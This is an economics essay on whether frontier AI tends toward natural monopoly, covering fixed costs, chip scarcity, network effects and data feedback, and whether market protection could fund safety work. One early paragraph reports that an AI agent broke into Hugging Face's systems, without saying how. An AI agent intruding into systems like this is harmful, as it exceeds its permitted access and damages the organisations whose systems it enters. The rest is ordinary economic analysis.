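# Increasing returns in frontier AI and the case for market protection to fund safety work

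## What frontier developers sell, and the argument for protecting them

Increasing returns are mechanisms that make it easier for whatever is larger or further ahead to grow or extend its lead. Economists use the idea to explain why some markets settle on a single supplier or technical standard. In recent years, economists and legal scholars have applied it to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

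Frontier developers spend very large sums before they sell anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Competitors can often match a new model some months later for far less money. Some people therefore expect the market to end up with one or two firms, while others expect copying to leave developers too poor to pay for safety work and would protect them from rivals to prevent this. Safety work here means research, testing, safeguards, security and deliberate delay intended to reduce harm from AI models.

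### Weights, access and safety research

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "AI" as a single product. A frontier developer has at least three things of value, which differ in whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if the owner can keep others from using it, which is hard to do with a street lamp.

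Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. They are non-rival because they are a computer file, and a second copy takes nothing from the first. Running a copy requires chips, which are rival, but chips are a separate good. Weights are excludable if the developer keeps them on a well-guarded server. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, run and adapt. These open weights are only nominally excludable, through licence terms, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

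Developers sell access to a model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which a customer's software sends requests, and keep the weights themselves. They can easily exclude a customer by closing an account, or block a whole class of requests. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports that after an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, commercial APIs blocked the forensic analysis of more than 17,000 events. The company finished the analysis in hours with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, where no developer could block the requests.

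API access is also rival, at least while chips are scarce, because every request occupies some of them. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If chips were idle, access would be less rival, since one more request would not displace another. Controlling access also protects the weights better than it protects the model's capabilities. Customers keep the outputs they pay for, and some use them to train another model, a practice called distillation.

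Safety research is the part of safety work that produces knowledge, such as a method for detecting deception in a model. This knowledge is non-rival, and publishing it makes it non-excludable as well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes such research as mostly intangible, with upfront costs and likely spillovers (benefits to others who do not pay for it), and concludes that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied. A developer could make its findings excludable by keeping them secret, but its rivals' models would then stay less safe than they could have been.

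The rest of safety work, such as a month of testing before release, uses up staff time and chips but produces little that a competitor can reuse. The developer still doesn't capture the benefit, because preventing a harm is worth most to people who may never have bought access. Safety work therefore benefits both rivals, who gain knowledge, and the public, who avoid harm. A legal right against copying could stop rivals from using that knowledge, but it wouldn't help the developer earn anything from the harm the public avoids, which limits what such a right could achieve.

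### Forms of increasing returns

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, and a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. When fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low, the average cost of a unit falls as output rises, an effect called economies of scale. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a ping-pong-ball factory, which is expensive to build but cheap to run.

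A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Data feedback occurs when use of a product produces data that improves it, which attracts more use. For example, a navigation app learns about traffic jams from its own drivers. Tipping occurs when a supplier's lead passes a threshold and the market moves from several suppliers to one. Similarly, drivers on an island with no traffic rules would soon all keep to the same side of the road, and the first few cars might determine which side.

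Tipping is an outcome, and the other three are possible causes of it. Economies of scale are the weakest of them. Suppose a firm pays $1 billion to set up and $1 for each unit after that. Its average cost is

average cost = $1 billion ÷ units sold + $1.

The average cost per unit is $2 at one billion units, $1.50 at two billion, $1.10 at ten billion, and $1.05 at twenty billion. Doubling in size therefore saves 50 cents per unit early on but only 5 cents later. Once two or three firms are large, the leader's cost advantage is small enough that a buyer who slightly prefers a rival's product will stay with the rival. Goldstein and Salib also point out that when a large firm's first factory is full, a different firm may be able to build the second at lower cost. They note that airlines and power plants have high fixed and low marginal costs, yet these markets turned out not to be natural monopolies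 (markets that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could).

The ping-pong ball factory example can also show the opposite. If one plant can supply the whole world and all balls are alike, a second plant starts a price war, the price falls to marginal cost, and neither owner recovers the investment. That market tips because it combines scale with identical goods and spare capacity. Two hosts serving the same open weights sell nearly identical goods. The example is a poor match for API access to two different closed models running on chips that are already busy.

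### Arthur, and Katz and Shapiro

The modern theory of tipping owes much to two articles of the 1980s. One of them, W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), showed how chance can decide which technology comes to dominate a market. Arthur had set out the model six years earlier in a working paper for IIASA, a research institute in Austria. Silicon Valley took up the idea in the 1990s. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, crediting the idea for the launch of the programming language Java.

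That working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, models competition between two technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, half of them inclined towards A and half towards B, and each picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment. Each earlier adopter of a technology raises its worth by a fixed amount. If buyers inclined towards A initially value it 10 points above B, and each adopter adds 0.1 points, they will switch to B once it leads by more than 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 adopters. Buyers inclined towards B also choose it, so from then on B's lead can only grow. Until then, the lead moves up and down at random, and with probability one it eventually reaches a threshold in favour of either A or B.

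An observer who knows every buyer's preferences can only calculate each technology's chance of winning the market. The winner may be the worse technology, and once the market has locked in, a small tax or subsidy won't switch it to another one.

This result applies to frontier AI less than people often suppose, because its assumptions fit the case badly. Buyers in Arthur's model choose once and keep what they chose, while many API customers can switch suppliers or use several. Arthur also assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their price. He expressly left out patentable techniques and trade secrets, and closed model weights are a trade secret. He also found that both technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption run out, which is especially relevant to data feedback. Schrepel and Pentland (2023) argued early on, in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, that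 user data gives AI models increasing returns, but even they expected the ten-millionth user to improve a model proportionally less than the first.

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, worked on the demand side. In their model a buyer will pay r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer with no other users and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y members. The extra value rises with size, but by less and less. If the firms' products do not work together, there is always an equilibrium in which all the firms share the market equally. There may also be one in which a single firm has everything. This second kind exists if and only if

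v(A) ≥ A,

where A is the highest r of any buyer. (The model's units let A stand for a price and for a number of buyers.) If the keenest buyer would pay 100 for the product alone, one firm can hold the market only if a network of 100 buyers adds at least 100 to what each would pay. That is a demanding condition. Where it holds, the same costs and tastes are consistent with one firm or with many, and expectations settle the matter: a seller that buyers expect to dominate can charge more, and does dominate.

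Fixed costs matter little here. Katz and Shapiro note that fixed costs have no effect on the equilibrium as long as a firm's revenue covers them. These costs do limit how many firms a market can hold, but that limit could be one or five.

### The six premises

Market protection is any legal shelter from rivals. It includes exclusivity, the right to stop others from selling, copying or imitating something for a set time, as well as antitrust waivers and licences that few can obtain. The case for using it to pay for safety work depends on six premises.

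1. *Frontier models cost too much for a competitive market to repay.* The 2025 figures for Anthropic fit this, and the 2026 figures fit it less well. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $16.3 billion against $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs, and in the second quarter it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. The fixed costs are real enough. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year's computing bill went on training, research and internal use, against $2.38 billion for serving customers. But high fixed costs and unrecoverable costs are different things. Anthropic has also committed $417 billion to computing since the end of 2025, so one good quarter does not settle the question.

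2. *Rivals copy the results cheaply.* A fast follower is a developer that matches the frontier some months later at much lower cost. Goldstein and Salib cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 far outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, which had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that came before the training run, so the true gap is narrower.

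3. *Competition squeezes safety work, because much of its benefit goes to others.* The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects tend to discourage safety spending, while conceding that direct studies of AI were lacking and that a firm's reputation pulls the other way. A commentator, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering documents as ruling out slowing down unless the whole industry does. The theory is less one-sided. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling to several competing firms. The provider may underinvest in safety because its fees do not fully pay it for the benefit, as the premise requires. Competition among its customers, however, generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the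 industry's profit. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, and leaves catastrophic risks aside.

4. *Protection would raise profits.* This sounds like the safest of the six, but it depends on drafting. Arthur considered giving pioneers of a technology limited rights to payment from later users, and saw the difficulty in 1983: latecomers step around a narrow right, and a broad one stops other people from exploring. Goldstein and Salib agree that a bit of market power can reward innovation. They think the months before fast followers catch up may already supply it, with no new law.

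5. *Protected firms would spend enough of the extra profit on safety.* Nothing in the first four premises implies this one. Profit above what is needed to keep a firm in the market, which economists call rent, can just as well pay for a larger training run or go to shareholders. Unless the law makes protection conditional on the safety work, the firm collects the rent either way. "Enough" is a further hurdle, since even a generous firm may spend much less than the public would want.

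6. *No cheaper tool would do.* Public grants are the usual remedy for research with large spillovers, and safety standards that bind every developer would stop any one of them from gaining by cutting corners. A narrow antitrust waiver is a cheaper tool in one respect, since it could let developers agree to a joint pause, which Lawfare calls a hard case under current law, without giving anyone an exclusive right to sell.

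A defender of the argument could drop the first premise and still claim that a profitable developer will neglect safety work that benefits others. The fifth premise is essential, because without it protection would fund something other than safety.

Strong increasing returns in frontier AI would already protect the leading developer from its rivals, so legal protection would add little to what it can spend on safety. If increasing returns are weak, protection must come from law, and the public would face higher prices and have fewer suppliers to choose from.

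## Training costs and natural monopoly

Training costs are the most familiar reason to expect strong increasing returns in frontier AI, because a second developer seems to repeat the first one's spending needlessly. People who argue this way often confuse the claim that one firm could supply everyone at the lowest total cost with the claim that only one firm can stay in business. The first claim holds for almost anything with a fixed cost, but the second requires much stronger conditions.

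### Subadditive costs

Economists define a natural monopoly by a property called subadditivity. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing Q units. Costs are subadditive if one firm can always produce the total more cheaply than two firms that divide it between them:

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where Q = Q1 + Q2.

If a firm pays F to set up and c for each unit, producing Q units costs C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms that share this output pay F + cQ1 and F + cQ2, or 2F + cQ in total. That is F more than one firm would pay, however the two divide the output and however large the market is. If F is $10 billion, the second firm adds $10 billion to the total cost whether the market is worth $20 billion or $20 trillion.

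The bread market on a street with two bakeries is a natural monopoly in this sense if each bakery has to pay for an oven and neither oven is ever full, though both may still do good business. Subadditivity measures the cost of duplicating the setup but leaves out what buyers get in return, such as lower prices or a different kind of bread.

The marginal cost, c, is close to zero for model weights but matters much more for API access, which uses chips. Safety research, like weights, costs almost nothing to copy, so when five developers separately discover the same way to detect deception, each pays for work that only one of them needed to do. That is a reason to share the discovery, but it won't tip the market toward a single developer, because developers sell hardly any safety research.

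### How many firms fit

To count the firms that can survive, we need a model of how they compete. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard one in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price then settles at whatever level sells the total. Let the price be a − bQ, so that a is the most any buyer would pay and b is how fast the price falls as output grows. Each of n identical firms then produces

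q = (a − c) ÷ b(n + 1),

and the price ends up above marginal cost by (a − c) ÷ (n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs, (a − c)² ÷ b(n + 1)². New firms enter as long as this exceeds F. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

The quantity (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market in dollars a year, and a monopolist would earn a quarter of it before fixed costs. F also has to be a yearly figure, which suits AI because models go out of date within months and developers have to pay for new ones. The figures below are illustrative and don't estimate the real market.

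| Market size, (a − c)²/b | Fixed cost per firm, F | Firms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| $160 billion | $10 billion | 3 |
| $160 billion | $1 billion | 11 |
| $640 billion | $10 billion | 7 |
| $1,600 billion | $100 billion | 3 |

In a $160 billion market with a fixed cost of $10 billion, three firms each earn $10 billion before fixed costs and break even. With a fixed cost of $1 billion, eleven firms cover their costs and a twelfth would lose money. Quadrupling the market while the fixed cost stays at $10 billion raises the number of firms from three to seven. If the market and the fixed cost both grow tenfold, the number of firms stays at three.

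The same numbers partly support protecting a developer from rivals. With three firms, buyers get $45 billion more in value than they pay, and the firms make nothing after fixed costs. A protected monopolist would make $30 billion and leave buyers with $20 billion in value beyond what they pay. The total is $5 billion higher under monopoly because two firms' fixed costs disappear, though two firms would do slightly better still, at about $51 billion. But buyers lose $25 billion so that the monopolist can gain $30 billion. The calculation also holds product quality fixed, which is a strange assumption for AI.

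Cournot's model also assumes less intense competition than the price war between two ping-pong-ball factories. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to such a price war, because many observers at the time believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's result. Frontier developers contract for chips years ahead and set prices later, so Cournot's model may describe them better than a pure price war does.

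### Sutton and rising spending on quality

So far, technology has determined F, as with the cost of an oven. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, pointed out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms choose some of their fixed costs. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size and gains little by spending more, but a breakfast cereal maker can always spend more on advertising, and the larger the market, the more sales a given improvement in the brand will win. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is endogenous because competition determines its size, and sunk because the firm can't get the money back.

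He compared food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, a large national market could hold many small producers. Where they advertised heavily, a few leaders kept a large share however big the market became, because they raised their spending as it grew.

A simple version of his model makes the point exactly. Suppose a firm must raise its spending by g per cent to improve its product by 1 per cent, as buyers value it. The number of firms then settles where

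n + 1/n − 2 = g/2.

In this equation, the number of firms does not depend on market size. If g is 8/3, the market supports three firms. If the market grows tenfold, the same three firms remain, each spending ten times as much. A higher g leaves room for more firms, because outspending the others then brings little improvement.

AI research supports only a rough estimate of g. Goldstein and Salib note that a model's capabilities rise as a power law of the computing used to train it, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If a doubling takes about a thousand times as much, g is about 10 and the market has room for between six and seven firms. But g refers to quality as buyers value it, which test scores measure poorly. A company might pay ten times as much for a model that makes half as many mistakes if it could then leave the model to work unsupervised. In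 that case, g would be far lower and the market would hold fewer firms.

Escalation also works less well where buyers want different things, because a developer that outspends everyone on mathematics doesn't automatically win customers who want a model for programming. Goldstein and Salib suggest that ChatGPT may solve a mathematics problem that Claude can't, while Claude writes better code, and that some customers will pay for both.

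### The case for natural monopoly

Tejas Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, applied the argument from economies of scale to machine learning and concluded that its applications "seem computationally subadditive" (quoted in Goldstein and Salib). The claim about cost is right for any product that fits F + cQ. Narechania, a legal scholar, also conceded that software's fixed costs were modest next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them wasted less. Anthropic has since signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Commitments of that size weaken the argument that duplicating fixed costs in AI would waste relatively little.

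Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman applied the argument to policy in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which treats training costs as a barrier to entry. According to Goldstein and Salib, their remedies include regulating AI companies as utilities, financing competitors and building a public alternative. Utility regulation leaves a single supplier in place and controls its prices, while the other two remedies are meant to add suppliers. The better approach depends on whether competition from a second firm would do enough good to justify the duplicated spending.

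In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models, but they later moved away from that view. When they first wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, and at the end of 2023 OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together held 69% of the generative AI market. By November 2024, when they revised the paper, 16 developers had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

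According to Korinek and Vipra's revised paper, rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but more capable models enlarge the market, and it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. They gave some weight to developers leaving the market as well as entering it. Rising costs seem to have contributed to the decisions of three smaller developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, to let larger companies take over their staff or technology in 2024.

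In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a study for the research institute RAND, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) drew up general criteria for natural monopoly, tailored them to the production of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses), and applied them to the market at the time. They considered only pre-trained models. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It accounts for most of the one-off cost, so natural monopoly is more plausible there than in the services developers build on top.

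Goldstein and Salib object that all of this work came before reasoning models, which improve by practising on problems with checkable answers, and before the cheap open-weight models that followed DeepSeek's release. But that timing alone doesn't refute an argument about fixed costs, because developers still have to pay for the computing used in this practice.

### Goldstein and Salib on fixed costs

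Goldstein and Salib argue that fixed costs are small relative to demand. They take a speculative figure of $1 billion for training OpenAI's GPT-5, add about $5 billion for running models for its users, and compare the total with the more than $13 billion in revenue expected for 2025. They conclude that fixed costs in such a market aren't high enough to keep competitors out.

The paper defines natural monopoly by subadditivity but then treats the ratio of fixed costs to demand as what matters for it. Under that definition, the ratio doesn't matter: with C(Q) = F + cQ, one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two even if F is a single dollar. The ratio does help determine how many firms can survive, which is more useful to know, so the slip does little to weaken the paper's conclusion. But under the textbook definition, AI could be a natural monopoly and still have several healthy competitors.

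The $1 billion figure is a bigger problem because Korinek and Vipra warn that published estimates usually leave out the many experiments and failed attempts before a final training run. For example, the research group Epoch AI put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023, which, given this warning, probably covers only the last run. Anthropic tells investors that any given run may fail after weeks or months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

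Company accounts now show what the whole effort costs. The figures below are in billions of dollars. OpenAI's come from Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, and Anthropic's come from Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's research line covers all research and development, while Anthropic's is a minimum that covers only computing for training, research and internal use.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
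|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.65 | 7.50 | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Revenue left after serving | 1.05 (28%) | 5.57 (43%) | 0.14 (12%) | 13.91 (85%) |
| Research | 7.81 | 19.18 | 1.20 | 5.93 |

OpenAI had $5.57 billion left in 2025 after paying to serve its customers. That was enough for five $1 billion training runs, but it was less than a third of the $19.18 billion the company spent on research and development. Its total spending was $34 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Goldstein and Salib's comparison uses the cost of a single training run. If it used all research and development spending instead, the cost would exceed the money left after serving customers.

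They anticipate part of this in a footnote, where they attribute developers' losses mainly to investment in research and growth and doubt that earlier investments have failed to pay off. The point about timing is fair, since research in one year pays for models that earn money in the next. But OpenAI's $5.57 billion in 2025 still fell short of the $7.81 billion it had spent on research in 2024.

Anthropic does much better. Its $13.91 billion from six months of 2026 exceeded its total operating expenses for 2025, which Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts at $12.65 billion. thezvi points out that by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion. So a frontier developer can recover its fixed costs, at least for a while, and Goldstein and Salib's conclusion is better supported than the figure they base it on.

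Even so, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, and partner fees and marketing took about $3.2 billion of its $13.91 billion margin, according to Hindustan Times. By subtraction, research and administration must have cost about $11.4 billion. Cournot's model predicts a high margin on each sale and roughly zero overall profit when firms can enter freely, and Sutton's predicts the same when competitors spend their earnings on quality. A fast-growing company that expects to be profitable later would produce the same accounts, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

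Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs fall over time. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a model halves every eight months, and ask what would have happened if the cost of laying railway track had fallen as quickly in the nineteenth century. They concede that building a second line would still have been wasteful, but argue that the waste would soon have been trivial.

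The halving applies to a model of fixed quality. A developer that wants to lead has to build a better model each year, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems grew about threefold a year over the preceding 15 years. If both trends continue for two years, today's leading model will cost an eighth as much to reproduce, while the leaders will be spending more than nine times as much on the next one. Cheaper imitation therefore helps firms that are content to follow, but it doesn't lower the cost of competing at the frontier.

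### Which grew faster, costs or demand

The accounts also offer evidence on the race between demand and fixed costs that Korinek and Vipra described. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, and its research spending grew about 2.5-fold. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold and its research and development spending about fivefold. At both companies, demand grew faster than fixed costs, which should have made room for more competitors. However, a single company's revenue is an imperfect measure of market demand, and some of Anthropic's growth may have come at its rivals' expense.

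Growth in demand has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, after growing roughly 140% in the second, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is approaching saturation. OpenAI's sales growth has reportedly stalled. A memo from its president, Greg Brockman, has made revenue the company's guiding measure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

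Computing commitments have not slowed in the same way. Observer reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its computing contracts in the year to September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion at an annual rate, so if revenue stopped growing today, the contracts would absorb all of it. Under Sutton's theory, spending should rise with the market like this. But the contracts pay for serving customers as well as for research, so only part of the rise is spending on quality.

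### When chips are scarce

In the formula F + cQ, each additional unit costs the same amount, c. For AI, c was not close to zero in 2024, although people who apply the formula to AI often treat it as if it were. OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-4o that year, which Korinek and Vipra thought was close to the cost of producing them. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that an OECD price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but that AI agents use far more tokens for each task.

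Anthropic's serving costs of 15 cents per dollar of revenue again make c look small, but that figure is an average. When every chip is busy, the developer can take one more request only by turning away another customer, interrupting its own research or renting more capacity at short notice. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says short-term capacity typically costs more per unit. The company spent $5 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the return to a loss to that spending. Anthropic pools its computing across all uses, so the accounts don't show how much of the $5 billion was spent on serving customers. The full amount equals 29 cents per dollar of the quarter's revenue, about twice the average cost of serving in the first half of the year.

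Rising marginal cost can undo subadditivity. Add a congestion term to the cost function, so that C(Q) = F + cQ + kQ². Two firms that split the output equally pay a second F but halve the total congestion cost, so one firm is cheaper only if

F > kQ²/2.

Suppose, again for illustration, that F is $10 billion and that congestion would cost a single firm $30 billion. With two firms, congestion would cost $15 billion in total and fixed costs would rise by $10 billion, so the overall cost would be $5 billion lower. Goldstein and Salib's example of a full ping-pong-ball factory works the same way.

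Whether a second developer lowers costs depends on why capacity is short. If one company can't build data centres fast enough, or has used up its credit, a rival with its own sites and suppliers can serve the next customer more cheaply. If the whole world is short of advanced chips, dividing the work between two developers doesn't produce more chips, and the two bid against each other for them. Anthropic describes both kinds of shortage. Financial Express reports that it competes for computing with larger companies that own data centres and design their own chips, and that all of them depend on advanced chip factories concentrated in Taiwan.

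Even a worldwide chip shortage makes it harder for one company to take over the market, because a leader without spare chips can't serve its rivals' customers. Cutting its price would only lengthen its waiting list. The same would be true of two companies hosting the same open-weight model if both were at capacity.

Long contracts could reverse this. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times. Once a company has signed such a contract, the cost of the chips becomes part of F, and using an otherwise idle chip adds almost no cost. If demand falls short, several developers could be paying for idle chips, and each would have reason to cut prices to put them to use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth of demand by a year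 could bankrupt the company.

Developers can back out of some of this spending. Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027, Tom's Hardware reports. SpaceXAI also develops AI models, so it is renting chips to a competitor. A failed developer could likewise recover some of its costs by renting out its chips, if others still wanted them, but it could not recover what it had spent on training runs.

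## Network effects, user data and switching costs

Even a market with room for several developers can end up with one if customers gain by choosing whatever others choose. People who expect this in AI usually point to "network effects", but they use the term for four mechanisms: direct network effects, indirect ones that work through outside developers and tools, data feedback, and switching costs. These mechanisms affect API access and open weights differently.

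### Four mechanisms

The telephone has a direct network effect because its users gain from one another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes this from an indirect effect, which works through a related market. A computer owner gains nothing directly when a stranger buys the same machine, but more owners attract more software. With data feedback, users benefit from what the maker learns from use. A switching cost is anything a customer must pay for or do again after changing supplier, such as learning a new program. It doesn't depend on other users, so even a firm with one customer could lock that customer in.

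API access has almost no direct network effect. A company that uses a model to sort invoices gains nothing when another company does the same, and may wait longer for an answer if chips are scarce.

Indirect network effects are more plausible. An application often has to adapt to its model's quirks, so moving it to another model is costly, as Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023). This switching cost becomes a network effect if applications built around the same quirks also work better with one another, as iPhone apps do, because each new application then makes the model more attractive to other customers.

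So far, many popular tools work with rival models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter, an online marketplace that gives programmers one standard interface to hundreds of models. Klemperer notes that such compatibility often cancels the advantage of a large customer base, since customers don't need to buy from the same firm to enjoy the whole network. Network effects could still grow. In the study's 2026 journal version, quoted by the German blog *KI ist anders*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write that complementary applications "remain in their infancy" outside a few industries.

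Network effects for open-weight models are most likely to come from derivative models and shared tooling. People who adapt a popular model to a new language or task often publish the result, and programmers write software that runs the model faster. Both make the model more useful to the next person who downloads it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* accepts that open source can create network effects that favour a few companies, but gives more weight to how open models lower entry costs.

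If everyone settled on one family of open-weight models, customers could still choose among suppliers. Demirer and colleagues found that at least ten companies hosted each of 14 open models in late 2025, and more than 20 hosted some of them. Much of the income from serving a dominant open model would go to these hosts, so its developer might have little to spend on safety work. An early lead has not lasted, either. Meta's Llama was the best-known open-weight family in 2023 and once led some uses on OpenRouter, but it accounted for at most a tenth of usage there in 2025.

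Safety research also has a network effect. A test for dangerous capabilities is more useful when several developers run it, because outsiders can then compare their models. This favours a common test but not a single supplier, since any number of developers can use the same test.

### When a market tips

A simple model shows how strong a network effect has to be. Suppose that products A and B sell at the same price and that buyers' tastes lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0 and B at 1. A buyer at point x loses tx by choosing A and t(1 − x) by choosing B, so t measures the strength of taste. Let v be the extra value of a product that everybody uses. If A has a share s of the market, its network is worth vs to each user and B's is worth v(1 − s). The buyer who is indifferent between them is at the point where

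vs − tx = v(1 − s) − t(1 − x),

which gives

x = ½ + (v/t)(s − ½).

Everyone to the left of x chooses A, so x is A's next share of the market. Each round of choices therefore multiplies A's lead over an even split by v/t. If t is greater than v, the lead shrinks and the market returns to an even split. If v is greater than t, the lead grows until A has the whole market.

The table follows A from a starting share of 55% when t is $10.

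| Round | A's share if v = $6 | A's share if v = $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 53% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 51.1% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 88.0% |
| 6 | 50.2% | 100% |

In *Two is enough*, Soeiro and Pinto (2023) give the same condition for two shops at opposite ends of a street. Both can make a profit only if the whole network effect is worth less to customers than avoiding the trip from one shop to the other. This assumes that every customer influences every other equally. Soeiro and Pinto show that two firms can also share a market profitably when customers have the same tastes, if the customers fall into two groups, one that mainly influences its own members and one that mainly influences people outside it.

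The model also predicts how much the firms earn. When they set their own prices and t is greater than v, A's share is

s = ½ + (price of B − price of A) ÷ 2(t − v),

and each firm does best by charging t − v above its marginal cost. Without a network effect, a $1 price cut wins 5% of the market and the margin is $10. With v at $6, the same cut wins 12.5%, because each new customer makes the product more attractive to the next, and the margin falls to $4. A developer that hopes to pay for safety work out of its margin is therefore worst off when the market is close to tipping but hasn't tipped.

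A winner's profit is limited too. With v at $15 and B selling at cost, A can charge up to $5 above cost. If it charges more, the customers who most prefer B switch to it, A's network loses value, and the other customers follow.

Switching costs can stop a market from tipping. When A has a share s, the B customer most inclined to switch would gain (v − t)(2s − 1) by doing so. In the example that tips, this gain is 50 cents at a 55% share, so a switching cost of 51 cents would keep every existing customer from switching. A switching cost of $5 would prevent tipping from any starting point. Suleymanova and Wey (2008), in *Bertrand Competition in Markets with Network Effects and Switching Costs*, reach a similar result in a richer model. In that model, large switching costs always lead to a shared market, while small ones allow either sharing or monopoly.

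However, new customers have no provider to switch from, and 57.5% of them would choose A. In a market that grows as fast as AI has, a leader could pull ahead by winning more of the new customers, even if its rivals kept all their existing ones.

### Data feedback

Data feedback adds to v by an amount that depends on how quickly learning slows down. If each doubling of users makes a product worth $1 more, a developer with 55% of the market has an advantage of only 29 cents over one with 45%, whether the market has a million users or a billion.

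Schrepel and Pentland expected learning to slow in this way, but still thought data feedback would be significant for models that serve the general public. They expected it to be moderate for models that serve one industry, since a model tuned to help judges write decisions is no use to a company that sells sporting goods, and small for personal models, which depend mostly on one person's data. Part of the feedback they describe is financial, because a developer with more users can pay more for exclusive databases. Sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had begun to sell licences, but a well-funded newcomer could buy the same licences before it had any users.

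The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), distinguish learning across users from learning within a user. With across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, which can attract new customers. With within-user learning, the product improves only for the person whose data it uses, as when an assistant remembers someone's projects. This mainly helps the developer keep existing customers, so it works like a switching cost.

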